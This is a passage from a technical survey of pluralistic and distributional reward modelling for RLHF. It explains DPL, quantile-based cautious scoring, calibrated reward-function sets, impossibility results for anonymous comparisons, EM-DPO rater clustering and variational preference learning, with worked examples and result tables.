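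The second test used 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. The researchers counted how often each reward model gave the harmful response the higher score. They also measured accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons, to catch models that became safer only by ignoring helpfulness.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
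|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, by 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, by 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Harmful responses to these prompts often score well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, so their distributions tend to be wide. The quantile is a cautious scoring rule because it penalises that width. DPL without the quantile did slightly worse than the standard model, so the benefit comes from using the quantile and not from predicting distributions alone.

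The standard model scored the harmful response higher in 47 of the 187 pairs, the cautious mean-and-variance model in 38 and the cautious categorical model in 25. The difference between 47 and 38 could be chance, but the drop to 25 is more convincing. The experiment tested only the reward models. A policy trained to maximise the quantile might learn to produce harmful responses to which the reward model wrongly gives narrow distributions and high scores.

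### The same rater judges both responses

The DPL loss treats the two scores in a comparison as independent, as if different raters had scored a and b. But the same rater judges both, and the same things may lead her to value both.

Suppose that u(a) = z + 0.1 and u(b) = z, where z is normally distributed across raters with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every rater prefers a. But if DPL gave both responses their true distributions, it would predict that raters prefer a only 53% of the time, because it draws the two utilities independently and b's is often higher. The average loss would be 0.64. With standard deviations of 0.01 instead of 1, the predicted rate would be almost 100% and the loss almost zero. Training therefore favours distributions with almost no variance, although the true utilities vary widely.

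The missing variation never affects the choice between a and b, but it can matter once there is a third response. Let c be a polite refusal worth 0 to everybody, while a and b are two versions of an answer that some raters value and others object to. Then a beats c 54% of the time and b beats c 50% of the time. DPL can match all three win rates almost perfectly by giving a and b standard deviations of 0.01 and c a standard deviation of 1, which puts nearly all the spread on the only response that raters agree about. The 0.01 quantile is then 0.08 for a and −2.33 for c, so the cautious rule picks a. With the true distributions, the quantiles would be −2.23 for a and 0 for c, and the rule would pick c.

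Comparing c with other uncontroversial responses would reveal this error. The HH-RLHF results suggest that the model often assigns the spread to the right responses, but a good fit to the comparisons does not guarantee this.

More comparisons of pairs would not reveal how utilities vary together. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis, 2025) proves this for utilities that follow a joint normal distribution, and shows that asking raters for the best of three responses does reveal it. For example, suppose each of three responses wins half its comparisons with each of the others. If raters' utilities for them are independent and have the same distribution, each response is the favourite of a third of raters. The same win rates can arise when two of the responses are near-copies, but then the third is the favourite of half the raters and each copy is the favourite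 of a quarter.

In a related result, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about who made each comparison, no method that minimises an average loss over the data can consistently estimate the variance across users of the reward difference between two responses. A consistent estimate approaches the true value as the data grow. DPL still outputs variances because its assumptions about independence and the shape of the distributions supply the information missing from the data.

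### What a wide distribution leaves out

Even a correct distribution does not show who disagrees. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) argues that DPL averages over the hidden context separately for each response, and so does not track the same rater's preferences across comparisons. Suppose half the raters value an answer to one prompt at 1 and the other half at 0, and an answer to a second prompt also divides them equally. The same people may like both answers, or those who like one may dislike the other. A policy that gives both answers leaves half its users with no answer they like in the first case, but gives everyone one answer they like in the second. DPL gives the same two distributions in both cases.

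A wide distribution also doesn't show why people disagree. In the college example, it could show that information about the Pell Grant divides users, but not that family income explains the division. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) argues for making the context explicit, by stating or inferring it, and then predicting preferences within each context. The developer can then decide how to combine the contexts, for instance by Borda count or expected utility.

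The cautious rule therefore penalises harmless differences of taste in the same way as serious conflicts about safety. Suppose 95% of users value a detailed answer at 1, and the other 5% value it at 0.3 because they find it too long. Everyone values a bland short answer at 0.4. The 0.01 quantiles are 0.3 for the detailed answer and 0.4 for the bland one, so the rule chooses the bland answer, although 95% of users value it less than half as much as the detailed one. Such cases could be common, because when Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements by cause, length was a factor far more often than refusals on safety grounds, which contributed to 16% of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample. A developer could apply the quantile only to prompts where a bad answer would be dangerous, but would need another way to identify those prompts.

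### Learning the spread from several raters

If several people judge the same responses, a developer can observe some of the disagreement directly. Zhang and colleagues used such data to train a mean-and-variance model with an added correlation. In their model, the difference between the two scores has variance

v(a) + v(b) − 2ρ√(v(a) · v(b))

where ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 1 and the two variances are equal, the total is zero, and a lead of 0.1 is enough to win every comparison. Zhang and colleagues set ρ from the share of raters who called the pair a tie, on the grounds that people score similar responses similarly. This is only a rough guide, because two responses can share a divisive feature and still differ clearly in quality.

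Their model also uses the strength of each preference. A score difference below 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Training fits the predicted probabilities of these labels to the labels raters gave. For HelpSteer2, where raters scored each response from 1 to 5, Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the distribution of those scores.

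They compared these models with the original mean-and-variance loss, using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters throughout. Accuracy measures how well a model predicts which response raters prefer. AUROC measures how well it detects pairs on which raters strongly disagree. It is the probability that the model ranks a random pair with strong disagreement above a random pair without it, so 0.5 is chance.

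| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all raters' labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Original mean-and-variance DPL | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance with correlation | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Classifier on 1-to-5 scores | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The original loss detects disagreement slightly better than chance but predicts preferences poorly. On HH-RLHF, its accuracy matched the standard model's, so this weakness may depend on the data or the training set-up. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the correlation, because the new model learns from ties and preference strengths, which the original loss does not use. The best AUROC is still modest, at 0.648.

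Such a model can still help find cases that people should examine. Zhang and colleagues used their classifier to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to real users' requests. Among the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 involved disagreement over whether to comply or refuse. The benchmark's judge favoured the response that complied in all 21.

In *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), raters sort responses into six categories instead of comparing them. Each category combines helpful, neutral or unhelpful with harmless or harmful, and has a fixed reward, from 1 for helpful and harmless to −3 for unhelpful and harmful. The reward model predicts the share of raters who choose each category. Its loss measures how far the predicted shares must move to match the actual ones, where the distance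 between two categories is the difference in their rewards. Wrongly placing 10% of raters in "unhelpful but harmless" (reward −1) when they belong in "neutral and harmless" (reward 0.5) adds 0.15 to the loss. Placing them in "unhelpful and harmful" would add 0.35, whereas cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, treats the two mistakes alike.

Raters judge each response separately, so this method does not have to infer the spread from wins and losses. But Li and colleagues train the policy on the average reward, so two responses with the same average get the same reward however much people disagree about them. The method resembles the regression on ratings described earlier, with a common scale that the developers chose. When people picked the best of five models' responses to new prompts, they chose this method's response 29.7% of the time and the standard RLHF model's 17.0%. The training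 ratings came from a commercial language model that simulated many people, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method learns real disagreement.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) directly estimates 19 quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.95, of the score for each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness or truthfulness. For the 0.05 quantile, the training loss is 0.95 per unit of error when the prediction is above the actual score and 0.05 per unit when it is below. The average loss is smallest when 5% of scores fall below the prediction. A second network computes a weight for each attribute from the prompt, and each final quantile is the weighted average of the attributes' corresponding quantiles.

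That last step can erase the kind of disagreement that DPL found in HH-RLHF. If every quantile for a response is 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the two attributes have equal weight, every final quantile is ½, which looks like agreement that the response is mediocre. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, Dorka's model scored 91.2, compared with 90.8 for a similar model with one score per attribute. The difference is small, and the benchmark does not measure disagreement.

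Dorka also trained a policy to maximise the average of −e^(−λr), where r is a score drawn from the distribution and a larger λ means more caution. With λ = 1, a guaranteed score of 1 gives −0.37, while an even chance of 0 or 2 gives −0.57. This rule uses the whole distribution, not just one point in its tail. The resulting policy had better low quantiles than one trained on the mean and a similar average reward, but these were measured only with the reward model used to train both policies.

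The newer *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a more flexible approach, in which a model generates sample scores for a response, so the distribution can take almost any shape. On HelpSteer2, human ratings often formed separate clusters instead of varying slightly around a mean, and the model's samples had several peaks more often when the ratings were more polarised. A normal distribution would represent two such clusters as one broad peak between them. However, each response had only three to five raters, so the human distributions are rough estimates.

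### Distributions over whole reward functions

All these models attach a distribution to each response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a small set of weighted reward functions. Each function scores every response, so it keeps together the preferences that one person might hold. In the example with utilities z + 0.1 and z, every function can rank a above b even if the functions differ greatly on how good both responses are.

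The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer one response equals the share of raters who prefer it. For k functions with weights α₁ to αₖ, the predicted share is

p̂(a, b) = Σⱼ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(a) > rⱼ(b)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The calibration error is the average of (p̂ − p)², where p is the actual share. In the example with A, B and C, two functions suffice: one with weight 0.6 that ranks them A, B, C, and one with weight 0.4 that ranks them B, C, A.

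Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for a single prompt with known win rates, but a small set can come close. If we draw k raters at random and use their true reward functions, the expected squared error for any pair is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share of raters who prefer the first response. This is at most 1/(4k), so some set of 25 functions has an average squared error of 0.01 or less, or a miss of about ten percentage points.

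Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove functions with extreme views without losing too much calibration. This guarantee is weak when raters are deeply divided. A function counts as extreme only if its rate of disagreement with raters is more than twice that of the best possible function, plus a margin. In MultiPref, an average of 63% of raters side with the majority, so even the best function disagrees with raters about 37% of the time. With a calibration error of 0.01, the threshold is at least 2 × 0.37 + 0.3 = 1.04. A disagreement rate can't exceed 1, so no function would count as extreme.

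To train the set, Halpern and colleagues fit a first reward model to the shares of raters who preferred each response. They fit a second to the remaining errors, adjust the weights, and add further models in the same way. The method needs several judgments of each pair, but not the raters' identities. The shares are noisy. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of a share estimated from m raters as p(1 − p)/m, where p is the true share, so with four raters and an even split the standard deviation is 25 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues show that this noise adds the same amount to every set's expected error, so it does not favour one set over another on average.

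On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single reward function could achieve, and the gains levelled off at about six models. However, the comparison treats the single function as if it predicted that everyone prefers the higher-scoring response, which gives an error of 0.16 on a 60–40 pair. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 60% for that pair and have no error. The result is more relevant to policies trained on the reward models, since a policy trained on a single reward tends to give the majority's choice most of the time even if the predicted win rate is accurate.

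The functions may not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it also would if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. A calibrated set of functions may describe either population, even though the compromise that nobody ranks last is B in the first and A in the second.

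Halpern and colleagues train one policy for each reward function and suggest several ways to use them. A chatbot could show several answers or combine them into one. It could also pick a policy at random according to the weights, which would preserve variety but might not please more people. If 60% of users want the long necklace answer and 40% want the short one, a random choice in those proportions gives users the answer they want 52% of the time, compared with 60% if everyone gets the long one. Matching each user with the right policy would do better than both, but the chatbot would first need to know something about that user.

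## What data are needed to tell raters apart?

Matching users with the right policy requires data that show which users differ from one another. Anonymous comparisons do not show this, but a second answer from the same rater, or a choice among three responses, can provide some of the missing information.

### Two populations with the same comparisons

The college example showed that two populations can give the same comparisons even though different responses are better for them on average. An algorithm that is given only the comparisons must rank the responses the same way for both populations, so its ranking is wrong for at least one of them. Theorem 3.4 of Siththaranjan and colleagues generalises this result to every algorithm that turns anonymous comparisons into scores by a fixed rule. Even with unlimited comparisons, each such algorithm fails to rank responses correctly by expected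 utility for some population.

The theorem allows raters who always choose the response they value more. But comparisons can be insufficient even if people with strong preferences choose more consistently, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the residents of two towns compare the long necklace answer with the short one:

| | Ashford | Barton |
|---|---|---|
| How often 80% of residents choose the long answer | 62% | 38% |
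| How often the other 20% choose it | 2% | 98% |
| Overall win rate of the long answer | 50% | 50% |
| Average reward gap in its favour | −0.39 | +0.39 |

A resident who chooses the long answer 62% of the time has a reward gap of log(0.62/0.38), or 0.49, and one who chooses it 2% of the time has a gap of −3.89. The average gap in Ashford is therefore 0.8 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 3.89 = −0.39, and in Barton, where the preferences are reversed, it is 0.39. The short answer is better on average in Ashford and the long one in Barton, but the data from both towns are distributed like fair coin tosses. An algorithm therefore has the same chance of ranking the long answer first in both towns, even if it makes random choices, so one that is right 70% of the time in Barton is right 30% of the time in Ashford.

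*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the impossibility result to every model in which choice probabilities change continuously with the reward gap. It credits the Bradley–Terry case to earlier work by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) also considers the possibility that some of the disagreement in two-way data comes from raters who find two responses equally good but have to choose one.

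### Two answers from the same rater

DPO and standard RLHF treat the pooled win rate as if it came from one person with the average reward gap. Shirali and colleagues add a correction for differences between raters, using the approximation

average of σ(Δ) ≈ σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V

where Δ is one rater's reward gap, m is the average gap, V is the variance of the gap across raters, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. As described earlier, anonymous data do not give a consistent estimate of V. Pairs of answers from the same rater provide the missing information.

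Let p be the probability that a random rater prefers the long answer, and J the probability that the same rater would prefer it on two separate occasions. Then J − p² is the variance of the choice probability across raters. In the undecided population from the 60–40 example, J is 0.36 and the variance is zero. In the decided population, J is 0.6 and the variance is 0.24. Dividing this variance by σ′(m)², the squared slope of the logistic curve, gives an approximate value for V. The researchers estimate J with a model trained on pairs of answers that the same person gave to different questions, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. The data must show that both answers in a pair came from the same person, but need not identify that person.

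In a simulation, Shirali and colleagues arranged 40 responses in a circle and created three equally common types of user, whose favourite responses were ten steps apart. The average reward was highest near the two outer favourites. Standard DPO favoured the middle one, and the correction moved the policy towards the outer two.

The correction can also move the estimate in the wrong direction when a small group has a very strong preference. In another of their examples, 90% of users slightly prefer response b to response a, by 0.5, while the other 10% find b offensive and value it 10.5 less than a. Response a is better by 0.6 on average, but b wins 56% of comparisons, which standard DPO treats as a lead of 0.24 for b. With V estimated from pairs of answers, the correction raises this lead to about 0.28. Differences between raters usually pull win rates towards 50%, and the correction reverses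 this regardless of which side feels more strongly.

Two choices per resident cannot distinguish Ashford from Barton either, because a random resident would choose the long answer twice with probability 31% in both towns. Three choices per resident are enough, because the probability of choosing the long answer all three times is 19% in Ashford and 23% in Barton.

### One answer from every type of rater

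Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can learn the policy with the highest average reward if it trains only on pairs of responses where all types of user agree. This result assumes that the developer knows all the types, that the types are equally common, and that one person of each type judges every pair.

If three types have reward gaps between a and b of 3, −1 and −1, the average gap is ⅓ in favour of a, although a wins only 49.7% of pooled comparisons. All three types choose a with probability σ(3) · σ(−1)², or 6.9%, and all three choose b with probability σ(−3) · σ(1)², or 2.5%. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 1, the sum of the three gaps, and dividing it by the number of types gives the correct average, ⅓. The same calculation works for any gaps under the Bradley–Terry model.

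This method discards more than 90% of the data in the example. If there were ten types, all indifferent, they would all agree on only one pair in 512. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and consistently must also ignore every pair on which the types disagree. Consistently means that the trained policy approaches the best policy as the data grow. The proof covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give the responses.

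A developer can avoid this trade-off by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores, relabelling the comparisons with the average and then running DPO. This method uses all the data and remains consistent, but it takes more training and memory.

Shirali and colleagues also tested the unanimity method on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. The trained policy's ranking agreed with the true average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for standard DPO. However, they created the training labels by repeatedly drawing choices from the three user types until all three agreed. The comparison doesn't count the discarded answers, and real raters would not keep answering the same question until they agreed.

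Even with perfect knowledge of the types, comparisons do not determine the zero point of each type's rewards. Moving a zero point does not change which response has the highest average reward, but it can change which type appears worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the only objective that ranks responses the same way for every choice of zero points is a weighted sum of the types' rewards, plus a constant. Max-min RLHF therefore needs a separate convention for setting the zero points.

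### Choosing among three responses

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) ask whether a developer can recover the whole distribution of preferences when each rater answers only once. They use the linear reward introduced earlier, φ · ψ(x, y), and let the weights φ vary by rater.

Two-way comparisons are not enough to tell raters apart. Suppose half the raters have weights φ and the other half have the opposite weights, −φ. Whatever one half likes, the other dislikes equally strongly, so every pair splits 50–50. This holds for any φ, so the data look the same whether the population is mildly divided, bitterly divided or indifferent.

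A choice among three responses can distinguish indifferent raters from raters with opposite preferences. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer have length scores of −1, 0 and 1. If all raters are indifferent, each answer is the favourite a third of the time. If half the raters give length a weight of 2 and the other half a weight of −2, the medium answer is the favourite only 12% of the time. In both cases, it wins half its two-way comparisons with each of the others.

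Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and colleagues. With unlimited raters who each name one favourite, and a choice rule that extends Bradley–Terry to several options, the data determine the distribution of φ if:

- each choice offers at least three responses;
- raters' weights are independent of the features of the responses they see, so developers must not show certain responses mainly to certain kinds of people;
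- the responses' feature vectors can take any value in an open region around zero;
- the average of ‖φ‖ˡ, written m(l), is finite for every l ≥ 1, and the sum of m(l)^(−1/l) over all l is infinite. This is the Carleman condition, which rules out some distributions with heavy tails. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy it.

The condition on feature vectors is hard to meet for language models, because a developer can't freely change one feature of a text while holding the others fixed.

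In the example with opposite weights, the average is zero for every φ, so the example doesn't show that pairs hide the average. Pairs can reveal it in this linear model, because when two responses are nearly alike, a rater's choice probability is close to ½ plus a quarter of her reward gap. If the residents of Ashford and Barton compared two answers that differed a tenth as much in every feature, the one closer to the long answer would win 49.1% of the time in Ashford and 50.9% in Barton. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility result, which assumes nothing about how the rewards of different responses are related. But it takes about 11,000 comparisons to distinguish 49.1% from 50% with 95% confidence, and a slight error in the linear model could change the win rate by more than that difference.

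To test three-way choices, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated raters with three personalities. Two of the personalities were exact opposites, each assigned to 30% of the raters, and the remaining 40% had the third. Each rater made a single choice, picking the phrase that best fitted her personality from two or three short phrases. The table shows how accurately the resulting policies predicted each personality's choices. EM-DPO is the researchers' method for grouping raters, described below.

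| Training method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| One policy per personality, with known labels | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory suggests, but accuracy was still far below that achieved with known labels. Some of the gain may also come from the extra information in a three-way choice, which shows that the favourite beats two rivals instead of one.

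### What several answers reveal about one rater

Three-way choices can reveal what preferences exist in a population, but a single choice gives little information about the person who made it. A developer needs several answers from the same rater to place her in a group.

Suppose there are two equally large groups with known reward models, and a rater makes choices to which the first model gives probability 0.7 and the second 0.4. After n such choices, Bayes' rule gives

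P(first group) = 0.7ⁿ / (0.7ⁿ + 0.4ⁿ)

The probability that the rater belongs to the first group is 64% after one answer favouring that group and 94% after five. But real members of the first group would sometimes pick the other response, which has a probability of 0.3 under their group's model and 0.6 under the second group's. Only 17% of them would give five favourable answers in a row, and with four out of five the probability drops to 82%. On average, it takes about 15 answers from a member of the first group to provide as much evidence as five favourable ones.

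More answers do not always reveal how strong a preference is, because a person can choose consistently even when she cares little about the matter. Halpern and colleagues list 2026 work on a different signal, the time people take to choose.

### Grouping raters with expectation-maximisation

A developer usually has neither the groups nor their reward models at the start. Chakraborty and colleagues learn both with a version of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with hidden categories. It needs comparisons labelled by rater, the number of groups, and a starting reward model for each group. The algorithm then works as follows:

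1. For each rater and each reward model, multiply together the Bradley–Terry probabilities that the model gives to the rater's actual choices.
2. Put the rater in the group whose model gives the highest product.
3. Retrain each model on the comparisons from the raters in its group, using the ordinary reward-model loss.
4. Go back to step 1, and stop when the results settle, for instance when no rater changes group.

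For the rater with five favourable answers, the product is 0.7⁵, or 0.168, under the first model and 0.4⁵, or 0.010, under the second. She therefore goes into the first group, and all five of her comparisons train the first model. If each round of training finds the best fit, no step can make the observed choices less probable overall, so the algorithm settles on a grouping, though not necessarily the best one.

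Chakraborty and colleagues tested the grouping method on raters simulated by GPT-4. They mixed 30 training raters from each of two groups and trained two reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter language model Tulu 2. After four rounds, the method had put every rater in the correct group. Results were similar on three datasets with different pairs of preferences.

This shows that the algorithm can work when its assumptions hold, but the test was easy. There were two groups of equal size, and the researchers gave the algorithm the correct number of groups. GPT-4 simulated everyone in a group from the same written preference, so the members differed much less than real people would. A real rater might want short answers about programming and long ones about history, and so belong partly to both groups.

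### Hard and soft assignment

Chakraborty and colleagues use hard assignment, which puts each rater entirely in one group even if the evidence is 51 to 49. Chidambaram and colleagues instead divide each rater between the groups in proportion to the evidence. Their EM-DPO trains one policy per group directly, without reward models, by repeating three steps:

γ(i, k) = η(k) · P(i's choices | k) / Σⱼ η(j) · P(i's choices | j)
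η(k) = the average of γ(i, k) over all raters
policy k = DPO on all comparisons, with rater i's comparisons weighted by γ(i, k)

Here γ(i, k) is the probability that rater i belongs to group k, and η(k) is that group's estimated share of the raters. EM-DPO calculates the probability of i's choices from the current policies, using the link between policies and rewards described earlier. The same formulas apply to three-way choices.

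Including group size can change the result. If the first group contains only 10% of raters, five favourable answers give 65% confidence, instead of 94%, that the rater belongs to it. Hard assignment would train the first model on all of this rater's comparisons, whereas EM-DPO gives them a weight of 0.65 for the first policy and 0.35 for the second. The disadvantage of soft assignment is that every policy may have to train on every comparison. According to Chidambaram and colleagues, Park and colleagues' 2024 method avoids explicit reward models, as EM-DPO does, but uses hard assignment.

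### Starting points and the number of groups

EM can give different results from different starting points. Suppose raters are split evenly between wanting long and short answers and, independently, between wanting a formal and a casual tone. With two groups, the algorithm can divide the raters by length or by tone, and a small difference at the start can decide which. If all the starting models are identical, soft assignment never separates the raters, because every rater belongs equally to every group and all the models receive the same training. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by first grouping raters with K-means, a simpler clustering algorithm. They suggest that demographic information could also provide a starting point.

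The number of groups is also hard to determine. Adding groups almost always improves the fit to the training data, until each rater has her own model, so a developer has to test the models on new answers. When Chidambaram and colleagues did this on two datasets, accuracy showed no trend as they added groups. The reward margin, which measures how strongly a policy separates chosen from rejected responses, improved little beyond four groups on either dataset. But one dataset had raters from four countries and the other had the three simulated personalities, so this test doesn't reliably find the true number.

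The four-country dataset has 1,500 simulated raters, based on real opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who each answered 32 questions. EM-DPO was more accurate than a single policy for Britain and Pakistan and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico, with differences of at most three percentage points. Its reward margins were clearly larger for all four countries. The test favoured EM-DPO because it used, for each country, the learned policy with the highest margin on that country's test data. A policy with a larger margin also separates responses more strongly but isn't necessarily right more often.

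Developers can skip the clustering if they group raters by a known label such as country, but raters within each group still differ. In the polls, 84% of Mexicans supported using the army against drug traffickers and 13% opposed it. A reward model for Mexico that predicts support is wrong about those 13%.

### How many answers are enough?

Without groups, a developer could try to learn each rater's weights separately. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this is possible if the developer knows the rater's choice probabilities for enough pairs. The pairs must vary in as many independent ways as there are features. A reward model built on a language model may use thousands of features.

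Each rater can supply less data if the raters have something in common. *One for All* (2022) assumes that every user has an ideal point in the space of features and prefers whichever item is closer to it. Users have different ideal points but share a measure of distance, which determines how much each feature matters. With d features, the shared measure has d(d + 1)/2 unknown numbers and each ideal point has d. For ten features, one user alone would have to supply at least 65 measurements, while 100 users together would need at least 1,055, or about 11 each. These minimums assume that users report exactly how much closer one item is than the other. Ordinary comparisons contain less information, so real users would have to answer more questions.

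Theory is less developed for mixtures of groups. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) notes that researchers did not yet fully understand when data determine a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. A clustering algorithm can therefore return neat groups even when another set of groups would explain the answers equally well.

| Data | What a developer can learn | What remains unknown |
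|---|---|---|
| Anonymous comparisons | How the population splits on each pair, and the Borda ranking | Who agrees with whom and, in general, which response is better on average |
| Rater identifiers with one answer each | Nothing more by themselves, but they make it possible to link later answers | The same as for anonymous comparisons |
| Several answers per rater | How much raters differ, which group a rater probably belongs to and, with enough varied answers, her own reward function | The zero point of each rater's rewards, and the strength of preferences that never waver |
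| Demographic labels | A reward function for each labelled group | Differences within groups, and groups that the labels do not describe |
| One three-way choice per rater | The distribution of preferences, if the reward is linear and the other conditions hold | Which rater has which preferences |

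## How does variational preference learning infer a user's preferences from a few answers?

Grouping algorithms such as EM-DPO need the number of groups as an input. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning (VPL), which instead describes each user by a list of numbers called the user latent, z. The list is not observed, and its entries have no meanings set in advance. A neural network computes z from a few of the user's comparisons, and the reward model takes it as an extra input.

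### From answers to a reward

VPL writes the reward as r(s, z), where s is a prompt together with a response, or the state of a robot in the control tasks below. For a user with latent z, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(a beats b | z) = σ(r(a, z) − r(b, z))

The long necklace answer can therefore have a high reward for one value of z and a low one for another. For a language model, VPL computes the reward in five steps:

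1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response in the user's past comparisons into an embedding, a vector that represents the text.
2. A small network combines the two embeddings in a comparison with the user's choice, which gives one vector per answer.
3. A self-attention layer, which lets the vectors influence one another, merges them into a mean and a variance for each entry of z.
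4. The program draws z from the normal distribution with those means and variances.
5. Another small network takes z and the embedding of a new response, and outputs the reward.

The network in steps 2 and 3, called the encoder, outputs a distribution because a few answers usually leave some doubt about the user. Poddar and colleagues gave z 512 entries in the version based on GPT-2 and 1,024 in the version based on Llama 2. Training requires several comparisons from the same person, but no demographic data or other description of them.

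### The training objective

The ideal objective would be the probability of the observed choices, averaged over every possible z. That average is an integral that nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Variational inference, the technique that gives VPL its name, replaces it with a lower bound:

maximise E[log P(the user's choice | z)] − w · KL(q(z | answers) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution and p(z) is the prior, the distribution of z before the user has answered anything, usually a standard normal. The likelihood term is high when z helps to predict the user's choices. The KL term measures how far the encoder has moved from the prior, and it keeps the latents of different users in the same region. Setting the weight w to 1 gives the lower bound. (Both this weight and the KL penalty on the policy usually go by the name β, but they are unrelated.)

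Suppose z has one entry, the reward gap between the long and short necklace answers is 2z, and half of all users want each answer. A model that ignores z predicts 50% and has a loss of 0.69. Now suppose that, for a user who wants the long answer, the encoder outputs a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The average loss drops to about 0.08, a saving of 0.62. But the KL divergence of this distribution from the prior is

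½ (1.5² + 0.5² − 1 − ln 0.5²) = 1.44

With w at 1, using the latent adds more in KL penalty than it gains in log-likelihood. A different encoder would not help, because the objective can never exceed the average log-probability of a single choice. For an evenly split pair, that is at most log ½, which a model that ignores z already reaches. The latent becomes worthwhile if w is below about 0.43, or if one draw of z has to predict several choices. With three choices, the gain in log-likelihood would be 1.85.

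In their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues set w to 0.0001 for a simple dataset and to 0 for a harder one. Setting w to 0 removes the KL term, so nothing keeps the latents near the prior or prevents the encoder from becoming overconfident.

In experiments, variational preference learning also needed data augmentation on larger datasets. Each training comparison was repeated four or eight times, each time with a different sample of the same user's other answers, so that the encoder would learn to recognise the user from any such sample.

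### Putting users' rewards on one scale

Poddar and colleagues found that the scale of the learned rewards varied greatly with z. Comparisons never determine the constant that can be added to all of a user's rewards, but the gaps between rewards can also differ from user to user. If a user always makes the same choice, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.007 at a gap of 5 to almost nothing at 50. Training could therefore end with a gap of 5 for one user and 50 for another, even though both choose equally consistently. A policy trained for both would then respond mainly to the larger rewards.

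Their solution is to replace each raw reward with an average win probability:

r′(a, z) = the average over b of P(a beats b | z)

The average covers a sample of other states or responses. Suppose three responses have raw rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for one user and 100, 50 and 0 for another. If a response's comparison with itself counts as ½, the new rewards are about 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17 for both users.

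This is the Borda count again, calculated separately for each user. A majority cannot outvote a minority, because the count never combines their choices, but it still mostly doesn't reflect how strong a preference is.

In a maze task, this method worked better than raw rewards or dividing by the highest reward. Dividing by the average reward failed badly.

### One policy for many users

The policy also takes z as an input. During training, the program repeatedly draws a z from the prior and trains the policy to earn a high reward for that z. For a new user, the encoder computes z from her answers, and the policy adapts to her without further training. This works only if the values of z drawn in training resemble those of real users, which the KL term helps ensure.

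Poddar and colleagues tested the whole procedure on simulated robots. In the maze, an agent had to reach whichever of two goals the user preferred. A robot arm had to put a box in one of two places, and a household robot had to put a bowl in one of five. Another robot had to tidy kitchen objects by function or by material, depending on the user.

With a single reward, the agent in the maze went to a goal that suited neither kind of user, and in the bowl task the rewards followed the majority's preference for the desk. DPL detected the disagreement but could not identify which user it was serving. VPL succeeded more often than both in all four tasks, and in the maze it came close to a policy that was given the true goals. It also did better in a maze with ten goals and in a version of the bowl task with 100 users. The researchers had programmed these users with clear preferences, so the tests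 show that the procedure works when a few answers determine what someone wants.

### Choosing informative questions

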